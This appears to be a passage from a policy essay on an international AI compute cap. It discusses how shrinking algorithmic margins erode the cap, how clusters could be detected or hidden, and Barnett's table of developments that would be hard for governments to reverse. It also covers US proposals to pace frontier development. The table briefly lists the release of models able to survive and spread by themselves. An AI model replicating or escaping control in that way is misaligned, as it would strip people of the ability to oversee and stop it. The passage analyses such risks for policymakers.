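A low cap can still work if dangerous models need much more compute than the cap allows. Suppose they need 10²⁶ FLOP. Training one secretly within a year would then take about 8,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide than 80. A treaty therefore has to protect the margin between the cap and the compute dangerous models need, which shrinks as algorithms improve. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold each year, a hundredfold margin lasts about four years. At the highest estimate, 60-fold a year, it lasts little more than one. This is the main reason the regime would restrict research.

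### Inspections and intelligence

Larger clusters also leave inspectors more evidence. A cluster of 8,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts before cooling, enough to show up in electricity records and perhaps in infrared images. A cluster of 80 would draw about 100 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary commercial buildings use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. No published study reports how often relying on power use would lead to false accusations.

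Intelligence agencies could look for the smaller clusters. Barnett suggests following supply-chain records and asking internet providers to look for traffic from distributed training, though skilled evaders might disguise it. Governments could also interview AI researchers regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the most capable models, so other governments might notice if many of these people disappeared into a secret programme.

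Purchase records, heat, internet traffic and witnesses are fairly independent kinds of evidence, so one forged invoice would not defeat them all. Several weak checks that draw on different evidence could therefore work better than several strong ones that all rely on the same paperwork.

Military sites are harder to verify because a state that is keeping the treaty must prove to its rivals that its bases contain no large untracked clusters, without revealing what else is there. Barnett cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If other governments did not trust the monitoring of a data centre, the host state could switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that they had no power. That would be convincing but would also end every lawful use of those chips.

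Inspections need to be backed by enforcement. Barnett says governments might, in extreme cases, have to stop a violator by military force. An assessor should count this as a drawback of the treaty, since a false alarm could start a war.

The verification tools a treaty needs most, counters on chips and proofs of training, are also the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that these tools need not be tamper-proof. As with nuclear inspections, it may be enough that tampering leaves evidence. That standard is reasonable if inspectors visit often, but much weaker if an evader can finish training before the next visit.

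### What governments could not undo

Barnett worries mainly that governments may decide to restrain AI after losing the ability to do so. The paper lists 15 ways this could happen and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer; a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive and spread by themselves |
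| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; distributed training; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; changes in world politics |
| Reversible | Successful tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; lack of enforcement |

The irreversible problems mostly involve knowledge and software, because nobody can take back a published method for training models efficiently or prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. The reversible problems are mostly political. For example, a government that refuses inspections today might accept them after a serious accident.

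The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. Societies have found it very hard to reduce the influence of other rich industries, so rating AI companies' influence as "reversible" may be optimistic. A ban on exporting chip-making machines could affect several ratings at once. It would help keep chip production concentrated, as Barnett recommends, but could make China less willing to accept inspections.

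Barnett also warns that there is no visible point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows before training a model what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early. A sceptic could reply that the same reasoning applies to almost any technology. Barnett's answer is to start with measures that cost relatively little and would be useful under many policies, such as tracking chips, funding research on monitoring, and requiring companies to report their models' abilities.

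One of Barnett's recommendations is to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from large data centres, which are easier to inspect. This would make a future cap more practical, but a less obvious drawback is that small developers would depend on cloud companies that may be their competitors.

### Proposals to slow AI development without a cap

Some employees of AI companies want governments to be able to slow AI development without banning it. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026), more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

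Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause. Under his proposals, leading developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training runs. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

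The same tests apply to the waiting period as to a cap. It would be easier to enforce at home, because evaluators inside a few laboratories could see whether researchers were using the new model. How much it would set American developers back depends on what other countries do. If American developers waited 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers did not, a single wait could use up between a quarter and three-quarters of a lead of four to eight months. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. But several waits in a row would be hard to sustain unless China agreed to wait too or export controls kept the lead long enough.

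Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the industry they regulate. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can pay for evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new competitor can, and Anthropic would help to shape the standards. But the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to request. A threshold that covered only the few developers with the largest training runs would put the duties mainly on Anthropic and its biggest rivals, but if it also covered much smaller companies, Sacks's charge would be harder to answer.
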